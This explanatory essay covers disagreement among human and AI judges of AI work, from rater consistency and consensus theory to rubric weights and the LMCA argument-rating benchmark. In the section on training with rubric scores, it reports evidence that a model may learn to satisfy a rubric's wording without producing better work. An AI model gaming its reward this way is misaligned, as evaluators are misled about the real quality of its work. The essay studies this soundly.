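*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which people rated the similarity of paired AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the first. Agreement between different people was much weaker, with an alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

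This suggests people had fairly stable views of what counts as similar. But "within one point" is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, and it is not directly comparable with alpha. Using the same measure for both comparisons would be better. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used kappa for both, but with only five repeated questions.

AI judges can be much less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. About 45% of the variation in scores came from a model giving different scores to the same answer. A single disagreement between such a judge and a person therefore shows very little. Averaging repeated scores would reduce the inconsistency but would not correct a stable bias.

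Asking people to rate the same work again can also fail to reveal their errors. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, and someone who misunderstood a table will probably misunderstand it again.

### Showing the evidence and clarifying the criterion

If a reviewer keeps the same verdict, the next step is to show them evidence they may have missed. Suppose a planner rejects the report's passenger forecast because it seems to count people twice when they change buses. A colleague points to an appendix where the agent removed the duplicates, and the planner accepts the forecast, so the disagreement was about a fact. If the planner had already read the appendix and still objected, missed evidence could not be the reason.

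A reviewer may also give in because a colleague is senior or persistent. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to reduce this pressure. Annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. In a later round, they worked separately and judged whether their own and others' reasons made sense. If someone rejected their own earlier reason, the label it supported counted as an error.

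In one case, annotators had given reasons for all three labels. After the second round, only "neither" remained, because the people who had chosen the other two labels no longer accepted their own reasons. Some of their peers still found the reason for "contradiction" valid. The method treats a label as a legitimate alternative when the people who chose it stand by their reason, but they can still be mistaken.

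Reviewers may also disagree because they understood the question differently, and clarifying the criterion shows when this is the cause. If one planner takes "served" to mean any bus stop nearby and another takes it to mean a bus at least every half hour, they may agree once someone specifies which is meant. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot in which researchers check whether each disagreement came from a mistake, unclear instructions or a question that depends on personal judgement. The form can also create disagreement by making a reviewer choose one label when two seem right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this effect from rater error.

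### Two reviewers and one policy document

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used both clarification and evidence. The AI agents in the study handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop in the benchmark tau2-bench. Each company's written policy sometimes requires the agent to refuse. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations, answering three yes-or-no questions about each. They could see the policy and everything the agent had done, but not the verdicts of any automatic scorer.

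| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Did the agent follow the policy? (after clarification) | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Was the agent right to change, or not change, the customer's data? | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Policy compliance was the hardest question to agree on, even though both people had the same document. They were unsure, for example, how to judge an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the mistake. They met and decided that only the situation at the end of the conversation counted. They then answered the policy question again for all 120 conversations, still separately, and disagreed on 31, down from 42.

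Kappa did not improve, because both now answered "yes" more often. That raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to 0.63, which cancelled out the rise in raw agreement. Someone looking only at kappa would conclude that the clarification had not helped.

The annotators still disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 conversations, with 80 disputed answers in total. They met to review the evidence and resolved all 80, although the procedure allowed them to leave a case unresolved.

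In that meeting, the two reviewers set a standard as well as examining evidence, so the 80 disputes were not necessarily all errors. They decided that when a customer confirms a change and then leaves before the agent makes it, the agent should still make the change. They applied this new rule to all seven conversations where that had happened. A different pair of reviewers could have decided the opposite without overlooking anything.

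The two annotators also worked for the same company, and one had designed the study, so they may have agreed more easily than strangers would. Im released a written justification for every decision. Someone could use these to count how many disputes ended because someone pointed out overlooked evidence, how many because of a new rule, and how many because one person gave way.

### Looking for stable groups

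Some disagreements remain after repetition, evidence and clarification. If they come from different standards, reviewers with similar standards should take the same side on many items. Careless mistakes would not normally produce this pattern.

Cultural consensus theory offers a formal test. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists who ask people about their culture without knowing the answers. The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that a given person is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another, so the questions must be about equally difficult. It also assumes that people guess when they don't know an answer.

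Suppose person i knows a share Dᵢ of the answers, person j knows a share Dⱼ, and each question has L options. The chance that they give the same answer is:

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

If one person knows 80% of the answers to a set of true-or-false questions, another knows 60%, and both guess the rest, the product of what they know is 0.48 and their answers should match on 74% of the questions. Researchers observe the 74% and correct for guessing to recover the 0.48. With at least three people, there are enough pairs to estimate how much each person knows. The method then gives more weight to the people who know more when it estimates the correct answers.

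If reviewers share one set of answers and differ only in how many of them they know, a single number for each person should account for how often every pair agrees. Suppose planners A and B often agree, and so do C and D, but agreement between the two pairs is no better than chance. If all four shared one set of answers, A and B would both have to know many of them to agree so often, and so would C and D. But then A would also often agree with C. Since A does not, the four planners can't all be working from one set of answers.

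Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to check whether people share one set of answers. The method looks for a few underlying patterns that could produce all the matches between people's answers. If they share one set, the first pattern should be several times as strong as the next, and everyone's answers should correlate positively with it.

They first tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Without using the answer key, it recovered the correct answers to 39 of the questions, and its estimates of how much each student knew correlated at 0.93 with their real scores. With the answers of only four students, it recovered 37.

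Romney and colleagues then applied the test to people in a Guatemalan town who had classified 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, the first pattern explained 69% of the variation and the second only 8%, so the 24 people appeared to share one set of answers. On whether a disease needed a "hot" or a "cold" remedy, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people fitted the first pattern negatively. The researchers wondered whether there were two subcultures, but when they analysed the other 12 people separately, they still found no shared set of answers. A group can therefore fail the test without containing two schools of thought, because its members may each have their own view or may be guessing.

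A city could ask ten planners to mark each of the 60 decisions in the bus report as acceptable or unacceptable. If the planners' marks mostly followed one pattern, most disagreements would probably come from differences in knowledge. If the planners split into two groups that disagreed on decisions about walking distance and low-income areas, the city would have reason to suspect different standards. It could then give all ten the same evidence and definitions and check whether the groups remained.

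Cultural consensus analysis can't work with only two reviewers. Romney and colleagues also say that personal preferences need other models, so a failed test is a warning but doesn't measure taste. According to *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide, the formal version handles only categorical answers, while an informal version needs fewer assumptions.

A stable group can also share a mistake. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares expert and crowd ratings of 1,600 summaries that 16 AI systems wrote of 100 articles. The system that wrote a summary explained 30% of the variation in the experts' coherence ratings but only 0.6% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance. The crowd's ratings instead varied with the article, perhaps because the crowd was responding to how interesting or readable the subject was. Since the question was about the summary's coherence,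 the crowd seem to have answered a different question rather than applied a different standard.

### Contested items behind an overall score

A single agreement score for a whole set of outputs can hide where the disagreement is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings from three earlier software studies. In the first, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. In the second, panels of three rated 1,163 summaries of code. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code.

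He and colleagues sorted the items by how closely the raters agreed. They counted a commit message as contested if its ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were at least two points apart. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| What people rated | Agreement overall | Share of items contested | Agreement on contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the commit message describe the change? | 0.57 | 45% | 0.24 |
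| Does it explain the reason for the change? | 0.69 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Is the code readable? | 0.23 | 7% | −0.02 |

All six people gave the same rating to 85 messages, but their ratings differed widely on 200 others. The overall agreement score, which looks fairly good at 0.69, combines both groups. The 200 are the ones to check for overlooked evidence, unclear criteria or different standards.

Part of the drop in agreement is unavoidable, because He and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the contested items and to measure agreement. Random error alone would give a few items widely spread ratings, and agreement on those would be low. The "contested" label therefore does not show that the raters had different standards, since one careless rating may have produced it.

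The same effect can make an AI judge look better than people. Researchers often combine several ratings into a single "gold label" that they treat as correct. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the gold label was 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the human raters was close to zero. To test whether this gap showed that the AI was a better judge, He and colleagues put a human rater in its place and used disagreement between the other two raters to select the contested summaries. The human in the judge's place appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, larger leads than GPT-4-turbo's 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

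If summaries are chosen because two people disagreed about them, those two are bound to show low agreement on them. A judge who played no part in the selection, whether human or AI, doesn't have this disadvantage and needs no special insight to do better. An AI judge's apparent success on disputed items is therefore weak evidence that it has found the right answer.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

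High agreement does not prove that reviewers are right. Romney and colleagues' method got only one question wrong, whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students wrongly thought he was. The method can estimate what a group believes, but it cannot correct a false belief that most of the group shares.

AI judges can also agree with one another much more than with people. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had two human raters and five language models judge 90 astronomy research questions that computer systems had generated from older papers. They used the abstracts of later papers to decide whether each question had been answered, partly addressed, raised but left open, or ignored. One human rater was a non-expert who had helped create one of the systems being tested, and the other was a professional annotation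 team. Neither human rater knew which system had produced which question.

| Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newest models agreed reasonably well with each other, but neither agreed with the professional team much more than the non-expert did. A researcher who tested only those two models might trust either as a judge because they agreed. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies consensus theory to people and language models together, warns that a set of models can inflate the apparent consensus in a culture.

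Mao blames the disagreement on the categories, particularly the unclear boundary for when a question counts as substantially answered. The non-expert labelled only 9 questions as ignored, compared with 24 for the professional team. The model GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same labels when Mao ran it again (kappa of at least 0.91). But when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, the model's agreement with its original labels fell to 0.57, so the written definitions had evidently not settled what the labels meant. Still, Mao compared only one professional team with one non-expert, so the disagreement could also have come from the non-expert's lack of expertise. A second professional team would have helped to separate the two explanations.

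Mao also tested for plain errors without relying on agreement, by giving GPT-4.1 papers that belonged to a different question. "Ignored" should nearly always have been the right label, but GPT-4.1 still found some engagement with 18 of the 90 questions, compared with 67 when it had the right papers. A city could similarly add a few deliberate errors to a copy of the bus report to see whether its reviewers notice them.

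People can also reach agreement by adopting a rule that doesn't capture what they meant to judge. Kraus and Kroll describe an attempt to classify violence on television where researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* at the same level of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

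Reviewers who trained together may also share a school of thought. Ten planners from the same firm might all accept 800 metres as a reasonable walk to a stop because the firm has always used it. They would agree perfectly, give the same answer when asked again, and pass the test for a shared set of answers. The city would learn that the distance was open to dispute only if it also asked someone outside the firm, such as a planner who works with disabled passengers.

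## Does judging narrower points reduce disagreement?

Reviewers who can't agree on which bus plan is better may still agree on smaller questions, such as whether the report explains its walking distance or whether an objection to Plan A is serious. They can score the work against a rubric, one criterion at a time. They can also rate the arguments for and against a conclusion without deciding whether it is right. In both cases, somebody still has to turn the small judgements into a decision.

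### How a rubric produces a score

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes scoring software that lets a rubric writer choose one of three forms for each criterion. A binary criterion is either met or not met, such as "the report gives a source for its wage figures". An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as four steps from "not helpful" to "very helpful". A nominal criterion has categories with no order, such as "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right". Each level or category has a value between 0 and 1.

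The author also gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for a fault that should cost points. If v is the value a criterion receives and w is its weight, then:

score = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

The software limits scores to between 0 and 1. One of its sample rubrics, for an essay on the Industrial Revolution, gives 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure and 8 for Britain, and deducts 15 for errors. An essay that meets every criterion except structure, but contains errors, scores (30 + 30 + 8 − 15) / 80, or 0.66.

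The software has an AI judge assess each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one does not raise the marks on the others. The judge has to explain each verdict and can say that it is unable to assess a criterion. The author decides how to score a criterion in that case. If the judge could not assess the essay's structure, leaving that criterion out would raise the score to 53/68, or 0.78, while counting it as zero would keep the score at 0.66.

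Judging each criterion alone can also lose information. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an AI judge on chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had marked against 27 binary criteria. It matched the human marks about 81% of the time. But on one criterion, whether the student "partially explains" a relationship, it matched only 5 of 32, giving credit where the human markers had not. A likely reason is that a neighbouring criterion covered full explanations, and the markers ticked "partially" only for students who had not earned "fully". The point totals fit this explanation, since the highest was about 8 and a student who could earn both would have reached 9. A judge given only the words "partially explains" has no information that a full explanation should not get the credit.

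The human markers did not always follow the rubric either. On another question, they adjusted 51 of 298 totals by one or two points and gave 13 students full marks without ticking any individual criteria. Evidently, they sometimes thought an answer deserved a different mark from the sum of the narrow judgements.

### Weights can carry the dispute

The two council members from the earlier example agreed on the plans' scores for ridership and coverage (9 and 4 for Plan A, 6 and 8 for Plan B) but weighed them differently. A rubric has to fix the weights, and they can reverse its recommendation:

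| Weights | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership 0.7, coverage 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Ridership 0.4, coverage 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The rubric at least shows the two members that they disagree only about the weights. If they had disagreed about Plan A's coverage score instead, they could have checked the map again.

Weights can also enter a rubric without anyone choosing them. If every criterion counts equally, the number of criteria on each subject acts as that subject's weight. Suppose a consultant writes one criterion about ridership and three about coverage (households near a stop, neighbourhoods served and schools served). If each plan gets its usual coverage score on all three, Plan B wins 7.5 to 5.25. With three criteria about ridership and one about coverage, Plan A wins 7.75 to 6.5. Neither rubric includes a stated priority, and a council member who checked each criterion for fairness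 might find nothing to object to.

### Which criteria drew the most disagreement

Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at which kinds of criteria judges disagree on. They had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark three AI research systems' answers to 65 research questions, using a total of 931 binary criteria. The two models disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. Because both judges were AI models, the results are not evidence of what people disagree about. The table groups the criteria by keywords in their wording, and a criterion can belong to more than one group.

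| Kind of criterion | Verdicts compared | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 2,793 | 21.5% |

Criteria that call for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, unsurprisingly caused more disagreement than those that check whether an answer lists certain items. But quantitative criteria caused the most disagreement and criteria about "depth" the least, even though quantitative criteria sound the most objective and depth sounds like a matter of opinion. Some of these groups of criteria are very small, and keywords are a crude guide to what a criterion demands.

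In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted an answer that Claude rejected. That looks more like a difference in severity than over particular criteria. Without an independent check, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate.

In the same experiment, the judges agreed on 78.5% of the individual criteria, but adding up each judge's verdicts gave the same ranking of the three systems on only 15 of the 65 questions (23%). Two random rankings would match about 17% of the time. The judges' averages over all 65 questions did put the systems in the same order, but a city that has commissioned one report does not have 65 results to average.

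### Standards written by experts

Evaluators sometimes disagree about a criterion because it is poorly worded, and rewriting it can help. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for rewriting such criteria, developed at the evaluation company Forum AI.

Senior experts first judge the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. Interviewers ask what they noticed and what would have changed their minds, because people often find it hard to state their standards in the abstract. A small group uses the interviews to draft standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons, and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently. A largely separate pool of experts then rates a varied set of outputs. When they disagree, a senior expert settles that case. If the same standard keeps causing disagreement,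 the team takes this as a sign that its definition is ambiguous or its scale has cutoffs in the wrong places, and revises the standard.

Goldfarb and colleagues accept that some disagreements have nothing to do with wording. They call it "reasonable pluralism" when reasonable experts disagree at a deep level. They pass these cases to a larger group that follows the same guidelines, and if that group can't agree either, the majority decides. The team builds an AI judge only after the standards are final, and it adjusts the judge to match the experts' labels rather than changing the standards to suit the judge.

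The first test was on AI answers about the news. On outputs held back for testing, two experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for neutrality, and 0.83 and 0.69 on the two measures reported for source quality. The AI judge's F1 scores against the experts' consensus were 0.86 for neutrality, and 0.81 and 0.97 for source quality. These are good results for subjects as contentious as neutrality, but they do not show how much the revision contributed, since the same experts might have agreed nearly as well on the first draft.

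Raters are asked only to apply the standards, so their agreement does not mean that they endorse them. A planner who thinks 400 metres is the longest reasonable walk to a stop can still apply an 800-metre standard correctly, and would give the same ratings as a colleague who believes in it. Goldfarb and colleagues choose panels with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds to try to prevent one school of thought from writing the standards. This makes a one-sided standard less likely, but someone still decides which kinds of variety matter.

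If five of nine experts accept 800 metres, a majority vote labels the case "acceptable", and the team then trains or adjusts the AI judge to reproduce that label. The judge's accuracy on that case measures how well it predicts the majority's opinion.

### Agreement among doctors and other professionals

Two large OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 show roughly how often professionals agree with one another. HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians. Even when physicians judged whether an answer met a single criterion, they agreed only about 55% to 75% of the time. GDPval asks experienced professionals from 44 occupations to compare whole pieces of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design, without a rubric deciding the result. They agreed with one another about 71% of the time, and an automatic grader matched their judgments about 66% of the time.

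Agreement in HealthBench was not much higher, although its questions were narrower. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the work, the raters and the possible verdicts were all different. A fair test would have the same professionals judge the same work both ways, with half starting with the rubric and half with an overall judgment.

Both benchmarks remain in use. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to how it tests AI models, lists the company's own version of GDPval and two versions of HealthBench separately from the tests it has retired. Because the experts behind the scores disagree this often, a difference of a few points between two models on such tests deserves caution.

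### Training a model on its rubric score

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, which may then learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria without producing better work. If a rubric for the bus report rewards "discusses the effect on low-income residents", the agent can add a paragraph about this to every report, even when it hasn't analysed the effect.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on instruction-following tasks with the rubric score as its reward. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. The model's average score on 81 validation tasks rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. When the researchers generated new answers and had a different model judge them, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

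Exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would honest learning if style is easier to improve than knowledge. The second check changed both the answers and the judge, so it can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also chose the checkpoint by its score on the same 81 tasks, which probably inflated the original gain.

They saw something similar when they used rubric feedback to rewrite an agent's instructions for reviewing scientific papers. With a vague one-line instruction, the agent scored 0.47. One round of feedback raised this to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 it reached with instructions written by an expert. Under a different AI judge, the rewritten instructions scored 0.74 and the expert's 0.78. The rewritten instructions beat the vague one under both judges, so the feedback did improve them. They beat the expert's only under the judge that had supplied the feedback,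 though the margins of error for the two overlap under both judges.

These results are weaker evidence than a clear case of cheating would be, where the score rises while people find the work worse. But they support keeping a second judge, or a few criteria, out of the training. Rao and Callison-Burch write that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", so a rubric that two judges apply in the same way may still reward the wrong things.

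### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

The other approach is to rate how good each argument is without judging the contested conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, apply it to what they call conceptual questions. These have no answer that anyone can realistically look up and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by arguing. Most philosophical questions are of this kind, and so are many questions about managing the risks of AI.

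Cooper and colleagues use the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most overall good. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true. But supporters and opponents can agree that cases where the theory conflicts with most people's moral intuitions are a sensible objection to it. They can also agree that problems with infinite amounts of good are a less central objection, and almost irrelevant if the theory's defender has limited it to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues therefore have raters judge each argument against a particular written position, which fixes what the argument has to answer.

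The same group, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built three tests on conceptual questions and combined them into one score for AI models. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the three parts:

| Test | What the model does | Items that count | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
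| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

Random guessing scores 0 on each test. The weighted ceilings add up to 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expected scores on LMCA to start levelling off near its ceiling about a year later.

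LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, is the part that tests whether people can agree about arguments. It contains 560 position texts, the 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 human ratings. The raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the argument succeeds in refuting those claims.
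- Correctness is the share of the argument that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing.
- Single issue is whether it concentrates on one point.
- The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength and then allows for the rest.

The rubric gives centrality a fairly exact meaning. Suppose someone argues that ridership will grow if petrol prices rise or a new housing estate opens, and that each has an independent 50% chance of happening. The chance of growth is then 75%. An argument that rules out the estate reduces it to 50%, a fall of one-third, so the argument's centrality is 1/3. If the argument only makes the estate half as likely, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is 1/6. This matches the fall in the chance of growth, from 75% to 62.5%.

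In one of the dataset's examples, the position is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that he ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to an objection that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. The raters could see which objection worked without settling whether facts alone can ever imply a duty. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9.

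### When narrower ratings create disagreement

Splitting a judgement can also make people look further apart than they are. Another position in the dataset defends approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can be honest without thinking about strategy. A critic describes a voter who does have to think strategically. Four people rated this argument:

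| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| LF | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The first two raters differ by 0.27 on strength, but their overall ratings are identical. One may have read the critic as attacking approval voting in general, which is important but which the argument only weakens, and the other as attacking the narrower claim about strategy, which is less important but which the argument nearly refutes. Raters differed in this way so often that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to resolve disagreements about strength and importance separately and compared only the product of the two.

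Epoch AI explains that an AI model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average human ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores whether a model is consistently harsh or lenient, so a model that rated every argument 0.1 too high would not lose any points. The ceiling is 85 rather than 100 because the human ratings contain some inconsistency that even an ideal judge could not predict.

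A model could also score well without following the reasoning. In the earlier version of the dataset that the paper describes, arguments written by AI models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore predict many ratings by recognising the style of writing.

### One researcher's ratings

LMCA is open to the objection that it relies heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of its 1,461 arguments. If each of her ratings counts once, other people supplied about 695 of the 2,140 ratings, so for more than half of the arguments the "average human rating" is hers alone. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), by other researchers, explicitly uses one person's ratings as the standard, measuring how far models' ratings of 747 LMCA arguments are from that person's. A model could do well on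 such a test by learning that person's philosophical tastes.

Cooper and colleagues' reply is based on 52 arguments, which four to six people rated independently. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing them in two meetings and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The table shows how far ratings were from the group's final average, on a 0-to-1 scale that combines the dimensions.

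| Ratings | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Individual people before discussion | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Individual people after discussion | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| GPT-5, then the best model | 0.17 |

The comparison favours the people, because each of them contributed to the average. Comparing ratings directly with Cooper's avoids this problem. Three colleagues each rated some of the same arguments as Cooper. On those arguments, their ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16, while the ratings of GPT-5, the best model, differed by 0.20 to 0.21.

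Some of the remaining gap came from mistakes. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings, which reduced her distance from the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see AI models' ratings while doing so, but thought that rereading had helped much more. Many large disagreements about correctness also arose because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the claims were true.

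After the discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less. A gap of 0.3 is still wide on a scale from 0 to 1, but the raters had narrowed their differences without agreeing on the underlying questions. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong an argument was even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

Three disagreements stayed large. The first was about what an argument meant, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. The second was about an intuition. The position was that only interference by other people can take away someone's freedom, and the critic compared a person born without legs with one whose legs the government had removed at birth. Cooper gave the argument 0.35 overall, and three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The third was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic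 proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have taken that objection into account.

The reply is therefore good evidence that Cooper's ratings are not peculiar to her, at least within this group, but much weaker evidence that philosophers elsewhere would agree. The 52 arguments are a small part of the dataset, and the raters were collaborators with shared interests, like the ten planners from one firm. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. They do not report how closely the same people agreed about the positions themselves, so the claim that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions is plausible but not directly tested. Asking an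 outside group to rate the same 52 arguments, and then to state their views on the 19 positions behind them, would test both points.

### What consistency can and cannot show

ACCoRD, the second part of the index, avoids human ratings altogether by testing whether a model's answers fit together. One copy of the model gives the probability of some claim A, and another gives the probability that both A and B are true. The second figure should never be higher:

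P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

An AI system generated nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types. Some concern preferences instead of probabilities. Only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the index.

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Plan A will reduce car traffic, and elsewhere a 70% chance that it will reduce both car traffic and pollution. At least one figure must be wrong, because both outcomes together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A reviewer can see this without knowing anything about transport. People have good reason not to rely on a model's reasoning about a subject where it often makes such errors.

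Passing the test proves much less. A model that answered 50% to both questions, regardless of their content, would satisfy the constraint. A model can also be consistent but badly mistaken, like someone who reasons correctly from a false belief about how many people own cars.

Consistency does not settle a difference in values either. Two council members can both be consistent if one gives ridership a weight of 0.7 and chooses Plan A while the other gives it 0.4 and chooses Plan B. But the test can reveal when a member does not follow their own stated standards. Suppose a member accepts the plans' agreed scores and claims to care equally about ridership and coverage, but still prefers Plan A. Equal weights favour Plan B, so the member has to change something. They may care more about ridership than they thought, or the rubric may be missing a third criterion, such as what happens to a particular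 route.

### Answerable questions within an open dispute

DTBench, the third part, concerns decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Its questions cover cases where someone has predicted the agent's choice or where the agent is dealing with copies of itself. The best known is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers the agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always end up rich. Others would take both, because the contents are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 either way.

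According to Epoch AI, 407 of the 537 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box, and are not scored. Random guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

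Leaving out the attitude questions is reasonable, because scoring them would only reward agreement with the researchers' own view. But leaving them out also means that a model can get nearly full marks while the dispute about Newcomb's problem remains unresolved. People who disagree about whether to take one box can still agree on what a given theory recommends, which makes that kind of question possible to mark.

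The bus report contains both kinds of question too. Arithmetic settles which plan wins under given weights, but choosing the weights is an attitude question. Asking council members to rate arguments would not avoid that question, because the objection that Plan A leaves some neighbourhoods without a bus is central only to a position that values coverage. Raters can judge the objection by the report's priorities if it states them. Otherwise each member will use their own, and their centrality ratings will differ for the same reason their votes do.

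## What should be reported when reviewers still disagree?

Suppose ten people have reviewed the bus report's access chapter, which applies the 800-metre rule. They have seen the same evidence, agreed on definitions and corrected their mistakes, but still disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, six general transport planners gave the chapter 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Four planners who work with disabled passengers gave it 1, 1, 2 and 2. The city could report this in five ways.

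| What the city reports | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label (4 or more is acceptable) | "Acceptable", by 6 to 4 | A clear verdict | The minority's view and how strongly people felt |
| Average | 3.2 | Some influence for every score | The split between reviewers |
| Full distribution | Two 1s, two 2s, no 3s, four 4s, two 5s | The split | Who is on each side, and any decision |
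| Separate scores by group | 4.3 and 1.5 | Who disagrees with whom | Differences within each group, and any decision |
| Decision by a named authority | "Recalculate at 400 metres", signed by the head of transport | A decision, with someone to answer for it | The reviewers' scores, unless the city publishes them too |

Nobody gave the chapter a 3, so a reader who sees only the average of 3.2 could wrongly conclude that reviewers were lukewarm. The average and the majority label also depend on whom the city invited. If it had invited four general planners and six disability specialists, and each group had scored the same way, the same chapter would have been labeled "unacceptable" with an average of about 2.6.

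A majority label can also make an AI system look more accurate than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that detects toxic online comments and scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority, the score fell to 0.73. No system could have agreed with everyone's labels, because the people disagreed with one another.

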